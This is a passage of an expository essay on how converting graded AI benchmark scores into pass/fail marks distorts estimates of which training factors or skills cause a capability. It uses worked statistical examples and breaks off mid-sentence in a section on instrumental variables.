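# How pass/fail scoring affects the causal attribution of AI capabilities

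## Pass marks, graded scores and causal attribution

Developers, governments and independent researchers test what AI models can do. Many of these tests produce a graded score, which can take many ordered values, such as a probability, a percentage or a number of steps completed. Testers often apply a cut-off to the score and report only whether the model passed or failed. A pass or a fail is easy to state and act on, but it discards information. Some of that information is relevant to causal attribution, which means identifying which part of a model's training, or which underlying skill, is responsible for its ability to do a task. Pass/fail results became controversial for a related reason: a cut-off can make a smooth improvement look like a sudden new ability. However, even a capability that grows smoothly can be hard to trace to a cause.

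### From probabilities to a mark

Given a question, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these probabilities turn into marks on multiple-choice questions. The scoring software starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and converts this to a probability. It then ignores any text the model might have written other than the options, and rescales the options' probabilities to sum to one. Finally, it treats the most probable option as the model's choice and awards 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is not.

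Suppose a model puts probability 0.06 on the correct option and 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 on three wrong ones, with the rest spread over text that matches none of the options. After rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1, the correct option has a share of 0.30 and the strongest wrong one 0.40, so the mark is 0. A larger model puts 0.12 on the correct option and 0.13, 0.03 and 0.02 on the others. The probability of the correct option has doubled and its share has risen to 0.40, but the mark is still 0 because the strongest wrong option has a share of 0.43.

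Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the score at each step of its calculation tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation with computing power above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling over the available options reduced that share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations again. Much of the loss therefore occurred before any cut-off was applied, when the score began to depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. The Brier score, a graded measure of the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, did not restore the correlation. Anyone who compares pass/fail scoring with graded scoring therefore has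 to specify which graded score they mean.

Graders can mark a written answer by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole output equals the reference answer. For computer code, they usually run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

### A score Z and a cut-off t

One simple model covers all of these cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses it to explain how a threshold can create an apparent jump. Let Z be the graded score and t the cut-off, so that the AI system passes when Z > t. Z usually varies between questions or attempts, and the pass rate is then P(Z > t), the probability that Z exceeds t.

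For multiple choice, Z can be the correct option's share minus the largest share of any incorrect option, with t = 0. In the example above, Z rose from -0.10 to about -0.03, so the answer still failed. For exact match on a ten-token answer, Z is the number of correct tokens and t is 9.

Zhao also includes the scoring rule in the definition of an ability, along with the sequence of models and the distribution of questions. Under that definition, an average score and a pass rate are different quantities, even when they are calculated from the same answers by the same model, and whatever explains most of one may not explain most of the other.

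### Three places for a cut-off

Testers can apply a cut-off to a single question, a whole test or a decision about safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes one case with all three.

Item-level scoring marks each question or task right or wrong. Anthropic gave the model 45 software problems that, by the benchmark's estimate, would each take an engineer more than an hour. Unit tests marked each proposed fix, so a fix that almost works can get the same 0 as one that does nothing.

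A test-level pass mark is a cut-off on the score of the whole test. Here Anthropic required the model to solve more than half of the 45 problems (above 22.5), averaged over ten trials. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 and failed, which is the same result a model that solved only two problems would have received.

A decision threshold is the capability level at which a developer or regulator says that safeguards or other action are required. In this case, the level was the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help. Anthropic warns that reaching the mark on a test does not settle whether a model has reached the capability level. The company also reports that it already meets the security standard for this level, although the model missed the mark on the test. In a 2025 update of its own framework, OpenAI settled on two decision thresholds, High and Critical,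 and tied each to specific operational commitments.

Pass/fail scoring discards more information at some levels than at others. Item-level scoring loses near misses but keeps 45 separate marks per trial, and their sum is a graded score with 46 possible values. A test-level pass mark reduces those marks to a single pass or fail. A decision threshold discards even more, because the verdict can combine several tests with expert judgement and staff surveys, and an outsider who knows only the verdict cannot tell which of them influenced it.

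### What it means to attribute a capability

A training factor is anything about how a model was made that its developers could have changed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such factors for 92 openly available models. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the number of tokens in the training data, the data's shares of web text, code and books, and details of the architecture. The catalogue covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards a model for good answers, is also a training factor.

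A latent skill is an ability that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from performance on several tasks. If the same models do well at word problems, debugging and planning, researchers might infer that all three depend on a skill of multi-step reasoning. Developers can't set a model's reasoning skill directly, as they can the amount of code in its training data, so claims about skills need more indirect evidence. For claims about a mechanism inside a model, Zhao asks for interventions showing that removing the component removes the ability and that restoring the component's activity brings the ability back.

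Causal attribution means estimating how much a result would have changed if a given training factor or latent skill had been different. For a training factor, the comparison is between two versions of one model that are identical except that the first has the factor and the second lacks it, though in most cases only one of them exists. If their scores are Z1 and Z0 and the pass mark is t, the effect on the graded score is the average of Z1 - Z0, and the effect on the pass rate is P(Z1 > t) - P(Z0 > t).

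The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the model further on those genomes and improved some of its capabilities. But nobody trained an unfiltered version for comparison, so, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how much the filtering reduced Evo 2's performance. The same study makes this comparison for another model, ESM-2, by training versions of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models. It removes documents related to biological threats from the training data and checks whether the filtered models know less about the subject than an unfiltered one while keeping their general knowledge.

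In these experiments, the researcher changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues call such studies rigorous but say they take a lot of computing power and development time, so they compare models that already exist instead. They found that information about data and architecture improved predictions of benchmark results by 3 to 28% over predictions from scale alone, and that models with more web text in their training data tended to do worse on truthfulness. The second finding is an association. A developer who uses more web text may also filter it less or train a model of a different size, so the comparison alone does not show what would happen if that developer changed only the share of web text.

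Even experienced developers can misread such evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on it in one-shot testing, even at the largest size. Because accuracy had stayed flat as the model grew, size looked like the wrong explanation. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model with a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, when its developers scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. On six other tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a graded measure kept improving while the usual metrics stayed near chance. A graded measure might have done the same on Word in Context and pointed GPT-3's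 developers towards size, but that is a guess.

### Two training changes and one pass mark

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 60%. Training change A raises one model's score from 20% to 55%, and training change B raises another's from 58% to 62%. Someone who sees only passes and fails will credit B with an improvement and A with none, although A added 35 points and B added 4.

The credit also depends on where the tester happens to put the pass mark:

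| Change | Score before and after | Pass mark of 50 | Pass mark of 57 | Pass mark of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 55 | Credit | No credit | No credit |
| B | 58 to 62 | No credit | No credit | Credit |

There is no pass mark at which both changes seem to have an effect. With a pass mark of 57, neither seems to, because A's model fails before and after its change and B's model passes before and after.

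Only B took a model past the pass mark, so it is fair to credit B if the question is which change turned a fail into a pass from where each model started. But suppose a developer applies both changes to a single model, with some minor work in between, and the score rises from 20 to 55 with A, to 58 with the minor work, and to 62 with B. If the gains simply add up, the same model without A would have scored 27 and failed. A was therefore as necessary to the pass as B, even though the recorded result changed only when B was applied.

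### Three kinds of harm

Pass/fail scoring can harm attribution in three ways, which need different remedies. Real scores vary between training runs, so suppose the scores in the example are averages and individual runs follow a bell curve around them with a standard deviation of 5 points. With the pass mark at 60, change A raises the pass rate from practically zero to about 16%, while change B raises it from about 34% to about 66%.

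**Lost precision** means that the estimate is noisier than necessary, which more data would fix. With ten training runs after change A, there is an 18% chance that all ten fail and A seems to do nothing. Ten graded scores would make the effect clear, because they would cluster around 55 instead of the earlier 20. A tester with only pass/fail results can still detect that A has some effect, but needs more runs.

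**Distortion** means that the estimate measures something other than what the tester wants to know. With thousands of runs, the tester would learn precisely that A adds 16 percentage points to the pass rate and B adds 31. Both figures are correct, but they measure how often each change moves a model across the pass mark of 60. Anyone who reads them as the amount each change adds to the score will wrongly rank B above A. More data would make the figures more precise without changing that ranking.

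**Lost identifiability** means that no amount of data would recover the answer. If we remove the scatter again, so that A's model scores exactly 20 before the change and exactly 55 after it, every repetition is a fail. Even endless fails would be compatible with a gain of 35 points, no gain or a loss, because they show only that both scores were no higher than 60. Scatter can help, since an occasional pass gives some information about how far below the pass mark a model usually falls. How much it helps depends on what we can justifiably assume about the scatter, and there are formal results on when such assumptions are enough.

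### Why the cause matters

Causal attribution matters partly because it affects forecasts. If a capability comes mainly from size, a forecaster should expect more of it in the next larger model. If it comes mainly from a particular kind of training data, a small model trained on the same data may already have it, and a forecast based on computing power would not predict that.

Causal attribution also matters for preventing dangerous capabilities, because filtering the training data works only if the filtered material produces the capability. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* takes little computing power (its main machine-learning stage used an estimated 0.83% of what training took), but it would achieve little if a model could work out the same knowledge from ordinary biology texts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes another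 technique, which concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training so that developers can delete that part before release. This technique relies on the same kind of assumption about where the capability comes from. The paper also cites earlier work by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the filtered subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. If Rathi and Radford had used only a pass mark that every model failed, they could not have seen this trend.

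The problem is more acute for decision thresholds. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that some models had clearly approached a level but might or might not have passed it. One of the company's current thresholds, for automated AI research, involves a causal question. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can reach this threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and it is plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. To decide whether a model meets this condition, the company first has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the automation.

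## What a cut-off does to the measured effect of a cause

With a small statistical model we can calculate how a cut-off changes the answer to a causal question. Let X be 1 if an AI model had some training factor and 0 if it did not, and write the graded score as

Z = a + bX + e

Here a is the average score without the factor, b is the amount the factor adds, and e is noise from everything else that makes scores differ between attempts or training runs. As before, the model passes (Y = 1) when Z > t and otherwise fails (Y = 0). We want to know the effect b.

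Suppose the noise follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation s. The pass rate is then Φ((a + bX - t)/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

### The cost in precision

Take a tester who wants to estimate a model's average score, and measure scores in standard deviations so that s = 1. The average of n graded scores has a variance of 1/n. If the tester has only passes and fails, they know the pass rate p, and its variance is p(1 - p)/n. To convert an error in the pass rate into an error in the average score, they divide by the speed at which the pass rate rises as the average score rises. That speed is f(z), the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, where z is the distance between the average score and the cut-off. The variance of the estimated average is therefore p(1 - p)/(n f(z)²), and the share of the information that survives the cut-off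 is

f(z)² / (p(1 - p))

When half of the attempts pass, f(z) is 0.399 and the share is 0.159/0.25, or 64%. The share falls to 34% at a pass rate of 10% and to 7% at a pass rate of 1%.

Suppose a training factor adds 0.3 standard deviations to the score, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With graded scores, they need about 175 attempts from the version with the factor and as many from the version without it. With passes and fails, the number depends on how often the version without the factor passes:

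| Pass rate without the factor | Information kept | Attempts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | about 270 |
| 10% | 34% | about 450 |
| 1% | 7% | about 1,900 |

Tests for rare dangerous successes belong in the bottom row. A tester who stops at 175 attempts per version should expect about two passes without the factor and four with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nearly all the attempts score 0, so the tester learns little about the factor's effect. The problem is just as bad at a pass rate of 99%, where nearly all the attempts score 1.

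Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, derived the same formula in a different way. Cohen examined how much of the variation in one graded variable another can account for after a researcher dichotomises one of them (splits it into high and low). A split at the mean left 64% of the original figure, a split one standard deviation away left 44%, and a split at 1.5 standard deviations left 27%. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a split at the mean cut the chance of detecting the correlation from 78% to 57%. Fifty unsplit cases would have given the same chance of detection, so the split was equivalent to discarding 30 cases.

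Some researchers defend splitting scores at a cut-off by arguing that a crude measurement justifies only a crude scale. Cohen called this a misconception, because splitting a noisy score keeps the noise and adds a rounding error.

The practice is still common in medicine. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026), a blog post about a paper written with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, reports on 21,435 randomised clinical trials, two-thirds of which had a binary outcome. These trials had larger samples on average than the others but also larger standard errors, and fewer of their results were statistically significant. The paper concludes that researchers recruit extra patients to make up for binary outcomes, but not enough. Some of this loss of precision was unavoidable, because some outcomes, such as death, have only two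 values.

AI scores are often far from a bell curve. An agent working on a long task may make no progress in most attempts and get a long way in a few. Cohen accepted that splitting scores at a cut-off can strengthen a correlation if the data are extremely skewed or rise in a step, but he thought such data uncommon in the behavioural sciences. They may be more common in AI testing. Clinical trials that count seizures or migraines also produce many zeros, and when a reader asked about them, Erik suggested that two processes may be at work. Researchers can then compare the share of patients with no events and, separately, the counts among the rest. An AI tester could likewise compare the share of attempts that made no progress and, separately, the number of steps completed in the others.

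### Cut-offs chosen late, and causes split in two

How much a cut-off distorts the measured effect also depends on when the tester chooses it. *Dichotomizing Continuous Predictors in Multiple Regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) describes researchers who try every possible cut-off and keep the one with the most significant result. When there is no real effect, this procedure finds one about 25 to 50% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. In data on 207 patients with a liver disease, the "optimal" age for dividing old from young was 45 when the analysis included only age, and 65 when it also included other factors. With the cut-off at 65, old patients appeared to have 4.2 times the risk of death of young ones. Choosing the cut-off in one half of the data and applying it to the other half gave a median of 1.8 times over 50 random divisions. Age is a possible cause, whereas a pass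 mark splits the outcome, but a tester who chooses the pass mark after seeing the models' scores risks the same kind of error.

Splitting a cause at a cut-off can also move credit from one cause to another. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) built a sample of 100 cases with two possible causes that had a correlation of 0.5. In an ordinary regression that included both causes, the first had an effect and the second had an effect of exactly zero. When they split both causes at the median and repeated the analysis, the second had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02).

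The same thing could happen when someone sorts AI models into large and small and into those with much and little training data. Among the "large" models, those with more data will also tend to be larger. The label "large" doesn't capture that difference in size, so the analysis attributes its effect to the data. A bigger sample would only make the mistaken result look more certain.

MacCallum and colleagues also found that splitting can raise a correlation through sampling error alone. They drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.30, and in 2,430 of them the correlation was higher after the split. A stronger result after a split is therefore poor evidence that the split was a good idea.

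### Only b divided by s

The precision calculation assumed that the tester knew s, the spread of the scores, but testers usually can't work out s from pass/fail records. The pass rate equals Φ((a - t)/s + (b/s)X), so it depends on a, t, b and s only through two ratios, the starting distance from the cut-off divided by s and the effect divided by s.

Suppose a model's average score is 10 points below the cut-off, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a training factor adds 10 points. The pass rate rises from 15.9% to 50%. If all three numbers were 20 instead of 10, the pass rates would be exactly the same, so we could not distinguish a 10-point effect from a 20-point effect with any amount of pass/fail data.

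This causes trouble in comparisons between groups. If the effect and the starting distance both stay at 10 points, but the noise is 10 points in one family of models and 20 in another, the factor raises the pass rate from 15.9% to 50% in the first family and from 30.9% to 50% in the second. An analyst who fits logit or probit regression, the standard models for binary data, will conclude that the factor works half as well in the noisier family, although it adds 10 points in both.

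*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) shows how a difference in noise between groups can look like a difference in effect. The data covered 301 male and 177 female biochemists who had been assistant professors in the United States. In separate regressions, each published article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%, a statistically significant difference. Universities could have rewarded men more for the same work, or women's careers could have varied more for reasons not in the data. Such variation counts as noise and shrinks every coefficient. Allison fitted a model in which all the underlying effects were equal for men and women and only the noise differed, and a test did not reject this model (p = 0.13). The records therefore could not settle whether universities rewarded men's and women's articles equally.

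Noise here includes every influence the analyst left out. In linear regression, leaving out a cause does not bias the estimated effects of the other causes if it is unrelated to them. Mood (2010) shows in *Logistic Regression* that with pass/fail outcomes, leaving out even an unrelated cause biases the other estimates. In Mood's simulations, one cause had a true effect of 1. Omitting a second, unrelated cause with an effect of 0.5 lowered the average estimate for the first to 0.95. With omitted effects of 1 and 2, it fell to 0.84 and 0.61. Two studies of the same training factor can therefore report different effects simply because one recorded more about its models.

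An analyst can still draw some conclusions, because dividing by s can't make a zero effect nonzero or reverse an effect's direction. If a single analysis covers two factors, with effects b1 and b2 and the same noise, s also cancels out of their ratio, so the analyst can say that one factor has three times the effect of the other. Allison uses a similar idea to compare groups. If we assume that one factor has the same true effect in both groups, the ratio of its two coefficients gives the ratio of the noise in the two groups, and we can rescale all the other coefficients. An analyst of AI models might assume this about computing power, for example, but the pass/fail results would not show whether the assumption was true.

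All this assumes that the factor doesn't change the noise. A reader of Erik's post, Mathias, pointed out that a treatment can change the spread of the scores without changing their average. If a training change doubles the standard deviation from 1 to 2 and the cut-off is 2 points above the average, the pass rate rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. The model has become more erratic, but anyone who sees only the passes will probably conclude that it has become more capable. Erik replied that whether such a difference counts as spurious is partly a matter of opinion. For a dangerous task, the extra successes are real, whatever produced them, but it would be a mistake to attribute them to a rise in average skill.

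Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, accept Allison and Mood's mathematics but argue that most researchers needn't worry about it. Suppose two flawless randomised experiments find that a treatment multiplies the odds of success by 6 in one group and by 4 in another. The treatment had a larger effect on success in the first group, whatever is true of any unobserved score. For Kuha and Mills, whether there is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. It exists only for researchers who care about the unobserved score itself, and they should try to measure it better.

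That is right for questions about how often a model passes, but forecasts and decisions about training data often depend on the underlying score. The advice to measure the score is also unusually easy to follow in AI testing, because testers have often already computed a graded score and then discarded it.

### Two equal changes, unequal credit

Even when the noise stays the same, a cut-off can make equal causes look unequal. Suppose two training changes each add exactly 1 to the average score, which starts at 0. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 2. The pass rate is 2.3% with neither change, 15.9% with one and 50% with both. The first change seems to add about 14 percentage points and the second about 34, so whichever one the developer makes second seems to account for about 70% of the increase.

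The developer would get a different answer with another cut-off:

| Cut-off | Neither change | One change | Both changes | Gain from the first | Gain from the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 34 points | 14 points |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 34 points | 34 points |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 14 points | 34 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2 points | 14 points |

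The two changes move the whole bell curve by the same distance, but the number of attempts each one carries over the cut-off depends on how much of the curve is near the cut-off at the time. On an easy test, the first change therefore gets most of the credit and the second seems to show diminishing returns, while on a hard test the second change gets most of the credit.

Each change raises the underlying score by the same amount with or without the other, but their effects on the pass rate do not simply add. With the cut-off at 2, each change alone adds about 14 percentage points to the pass rate. If these gains added up, the two changes together would give a pass rate of about 29%, but the actual rate is 50%. Statisticians call such a discrepancy an interaction, and the developer might mistakenly conclude that each change makes the other more effective.

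Pass rates can also be compared by ratio or by odds (the pass rate divided by the fail rate). The first change multiplies the pass rate by 7 and the second by 3. The first multiplies the odds by about 8 and the second by about 5, so by either measure the first change deserves more credit, unlike in percentage points. From the same four pass rates, one could therefore conclude that the changes reinforce each other (in percentage points), that they get in each other's way (in odds) or that they act independently (in the underlying score).

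An interaction that disappears under some order-preserving change of scale is called removable. Exact match makes a similar change of scale, because equal improvements in the accuracy of each token produce unequal improvements in the chance of getting a whole answer right. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus warned in 1978 against treating removable interactions in memory experiments as facts about memory. An interaction is not removable if one change improves a model that lacks the other change but harms a model that has it, because no order-preserving change of scale can make the harm disappear.

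A developer can remove the arbitrary advantage of the change added second by testing each change alone as well as both together, then averaging each change's gain over the two possible orders. In the example, both changes would then get the same credit, about 24 points. The size of the credit still depends on the cut-off, and the developer has to train two extra versions of the model.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

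Pass/fail outcomes invite another kind of causal question: did the model pass because of the factor? The answer concerns individual cases. A case here is a single attempt, question or training run, and each case has two possible results, one with the factor and one without. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Jin Tian studied three quantities of this kind, called the probabilities of causation:

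- The **probability of necessity** applies to cases that had the factor and passed. It is the share of them that would have failed without it.
- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to cases that lacked the factor and failed. It is the share that would have passed with it.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is the share of all cases that would pass with the factor and fail without it.

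Suppose a randomised comparison finds a pass rate of 30% without the factor and 50% with it. It is tempting to say that the factor made the difference in 20% of cases, but the data allow other answers. In every 100 cases, the counts could be as in either column:

| What would happen | Least possible effect | Greatest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with or without the factor | 30 | 0 |
| Pass only with the factor | 20 | 50 |
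| Pass only without the factor | 0 | 30 |
| Fail with or without the factor | 50 | 20 |

Both columns give pass rates of 50% with the factor and 30% without it. In the left-hand column the factor helps 20 cases and harms none, while in the right-hand column it helps 50 and harms 30. The probability of necessity and sufficiency can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 50%. A larger experiment would not narrow this range, a situation called set identification. The probability of necessity is between 40% and 100%, and the probability of sufficiency is between about 29% and 71%.

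Monotonicity is the assumption that the factor never turns a pass into a fail. If it holds, the left-hand column is correct and the answer is exactly 20%, but the assumption is risky for AI systems. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that take images and video as well as text. It broke 10 tasks into smaller steps and, for each step, put a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer into the prompt. On reasoning tasks, wrong answers to the earlier steps improved the results of 10 of the 12 models, when they should have made them worse. The paper therefore does not assume monotonicity and reports only lower bounds for necessity and sufficiency.

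A lower bound can still be informative. In one six-step task, giving a model the correct answer to the second step raised its accuracy on the last step from 27% to 65%. The model had failed 73% of attempts, so the 38-point gain means that the correct answer would have prevented at least 52% of the failures. The model had scored worst on the fifth step, so anyone looking only at the score for each step would probably have blamed that one.

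Hu and colleagues used right-or-wrong marks throughout, and they could attribute the failures because they controlled the supposed cause. They had to assume that a model given an answer in its prompt is in the same position as one that worked the answer out. Their results show which step limits a model, but not which part of its training would fix that step.

AI testers can put the same question to the version with the factor and the version without it, whereas doctors can't give a patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. If each version always answers a given question the same way, the tester can count the questions in each row of the table above. These counts apply only to those two trained models, and other training runs might have divided the questions differently. If answers vary between attempts, the tester can again find only a range for each question, though it is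 often narrower than the range for the whole test.

Graded scores don't solve this problem. Suppose half the cases score 40 and half score 60 without the factor, and half score 50 and half score 70 with it. The factor might add 10 points to every case. Or it might raise the cases that would have scored 40 to 70, a gain of 30, and lower those that would have scored 60 to 50, a loss of 10. The average gain is 10 points either way, and a randomised experiment would find the same two sets of scores. With or without a cut-off, experiments that test each case only once identify average effects, not the effect on a particular case. In medicine, as another reader of Erik's post remarked, researchers often split a graded outcome because they want to label individual patients as responders to a treatment, but the trial usually can't show which patients responded.

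### Graded scores without a natural unit

The example of the two training changes depends on each one adding 1 to the score. A critic can ask what unit that 1 is in. If capability has no natural unit, nobody can say that the two changes were equal, so nobody can say that the pass rates misrepresented them.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is no such unit. A model that scores higher on a good benchmark is probably more capable, but Lewis argues that the gap in scores doesn't measure the gap in capability. One example is the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is how long a human takes to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes are the right unit, this update was a bigger advance than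 all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was a step of about 1.3. Lewis also found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in a straight line with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, so a steady rise in that share corresponds to roughly exponential growth in the time horizon.

Even without a cut-off, the credit each cause gets depends on the scale. Suppose training change A takes a model's time horizon from 1 hour to 4 hours, and change B takes it from 4 hours to 8. B added more hours (4 against 3), but A added more doublings (2 against 1). In Lewis's view, ability scales, which researchers estimate from patterns of right and wrong answers, have the same weakness, because the assumed shape of the curve linking ability to score determines the size of the unit.

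The objection is a good one against anyone who treats a graded score as the true measure of capability and a pass rate as a distorted version of it. Comparisons of how much two changes each added to a model, including the examples in this section, hold only for the scale used.

Even if only the order of the scores means anything, that does little to justify throwing the grades away, because a tester can still use the order. The Mann–Whitney test compares two groups by ranking all the scores, so stretching the scale doesn't change its result. Erik notes that for bell-shaped scores it keeps about 95% of the efficiency of comparing averages, while a pass/fail split keeps at most 64%. A tester who has the graded scores can also apply any cut-off later and see whether the credit given to a cause changes, which can't be done with only the passes from one cut-off.

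Sometimes passing is the outcome that matters. An exploit either gets into the computer or it doesn't, and a defender may care very little how well made a failed attempt was. The effect on the pass rate is then the right one to estimate, and the critic of graded scores can accept it too, since it needs no unit of capability. Royston and colleagues likewise call it sensible for a doctor to sort patients into those to treat and those not to treat, but they object to researchers sorting the data in the same way before analysing them. A reader of Erik's post made the same point using the example of a track coach, who has to decide whether a runner makes the team but doesn't switch to a stopwatch that shows only "fast" and "slow".

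Graded scores can even improve an estimate of the pass rate. If the scores follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, a tester can estimate the pass rate from the average score. When the true rate is 1%, 100 graded attempts give as precise an estimate as about 1,400 attempts scored pass/fail. This works only if the bell curve is accurate far out in its tail, and the tester has almost no data there to check it against, since only one pass is expected in 100 attempts.

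## When causes can be recovered from discrete data

The calculations so far assumed that we knew the possible cause and only wanted the size of its effect. Researchers often don't know which of two skills helps the other, or whether a training factor looks effective only because better developers choose it. They may have only a table of right and wrong answers and want to know which skills produced it. Statisticians have proved when such causes are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would reveal them. Some of the proofs support the claim that thresholding destroys attribution, and others contradict it.

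### Which of two variables is the cause

Suppose we grade many models on planning and on debugging, each in L ordered levels, and want to know whether planning helps debugging or the reverse. Ni and Mallick (2022), in *Ordinal Causal Discovery*, show that the answer is generally identifiable with three or more levels but not with two. They assume that the two variables have no hidden common cause and that the effect follows an ordinal regression model. In this model, the effect Y has an underlying noisy score, which fixed boundaries divide into levels, and the level of the cause X shifts the score up or down:

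P(Y ≤ ℓ | X) = F(γ_ℓ - β_X)

Here γ_ℓ is the upper boundary of level ℓ, β_X is the shift the cause produces, and F is a cumulative curve such as Φ.

Two levels are too few because the model then has as many parameters as the data has free values. If X and Y each have L levels, a table of how often each combination occurs has L² cells. The cells must sum to 1, so L² - 1 of them are free. The model needs L - 1 numbers for how common the levels of X are, L for the shifts and L - 2 for the boundaries (the first boundary is fixed at zero), which makes 3(L - 1) in total. When L = 2, both counts are 3.

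| Levels | Free entries in the table | Numbers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 12 |

With two levels, the model has as many adjustable numbers as the table has free entries, and it fits any table perfectly whichever variable we call the cause. With three levels, a table must satisfy some restrictions to fit "X causes Y" and some to fit "Y causes X". Counting adjustable numbers doesn't show whether the two sets of restrictions are the same. Ni and Mallick prove that if X causes Y, the reverse model can't reproduce the table, except for a negligible set of parameter values (for example, those where X has no effect).

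In their three-level example, X is at level 1 in 25% of cases, at level 2 in 25% and at level 3 in 50%, and Y depends on it as follows:

| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| Y = 2 | 34% | 14% | 34% |
| Y = 3 | 50% | 2% | 50% |

We can check the fit by converting cumulative percentages into positions on a standard bell curve. When X = 1, 16% of cases are at level 1 of Y (position -1) and 50% are at level 1 or 2 (position 0), so the boundaries are 1 apart. When X = 2, the percentages are 84% and 98% (positions 1 and 2), and the boundaries are again 1 apart. The gap has to stay the same because, in the model, X can shift the score but not the boundaries.

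If Y is the cause, the two boundaries between X's values must stay fixed as Y changes. Among cases with Y = 1, 12% have X = 1 and 76% have X = 1 or 2, which puts the boundaries about 1.9 apart. The distance is about 0.3 when Y = 2 and 0.04 when Y = 3, so no fixed pair of boundaries can fit. When Ni and Mallick generated 100,000 observations from this example, the best-fitting reverse model gave the combination X = 2 and Y = 1 a probability of 8.7%, but the true figure is 21%. Pass/fail scoring would leave only one boundary, so there would be no distance to compare.

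This proof has limited use for AI evaluations. Training comes before the test, so we already know that training could have affected the result and not the reverse. The direction of causation between two skills is often unclear, but the proof assumes that they have no hidden common cause. That assumption is doubtful because a larger model may be better at both planning and debugging.

Ni and Mallick's model treats the level of X as the cause, but a tester who grades planning from 1 to 3 has usually grouped a finer score into those levels. If the finer scores for the two variables jointly follow a bell curve, the tester cannot recover the causal direction from them even before grouping. Any direction found after grouping them would therefore come from the model and the cut-offs. Methods that infer direction from ungrouped scores need more, such as a nonlinear relationship or noise that does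 not follow a bell curve.

### A confounded cause and an instrument

A cause is confounded when something else influences both it and the outcome. Suppose the developers who train on a certain collection of code also tend to employ better engineers. Their models may pass more tests because of the code, the engineers or both.

An instrument is a variable that changes the cause, affects the outcome in no other way and is unrelated to the hidden influences. Imagine that the owner of the code normally charges for it but draws lots and offers it free to half of the developers. Some developers without the offer buy the code anyway, and some with the offer ignore it. The offer is an instrument, because chance decided who received it and it can affect a model only through the use of the code. Suppose the results per 100 developers are:

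| Group | Used the code, passed | Used the code, failed | Did not use it, passed | Did not use it, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 16 | 4 | 18 | 62 |
| Offer | 40 | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Over both groups, 62% of users passed and 22% of non-users. This gap of 40 percentage points includes whatever the better engineers contributed.

Chesher proved in *Instrumental Variable Models for Discrete Outcomes* (2010) that when the outcome is discrete, an instrument generally identifies only a set of possible effects, not a single value. For pass/fail outcomes, Chesher and Rosen give explicit bounds in *What do instrumental variable models deliver with discrete dependent variables?* (2013), which we can apply to the table. Chesher and Rosen assume that a case passes when a hidden score crosses a threshold and that the cause moves this threshold in the same direction for everyone, so the code can't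 help some developers and harm others.

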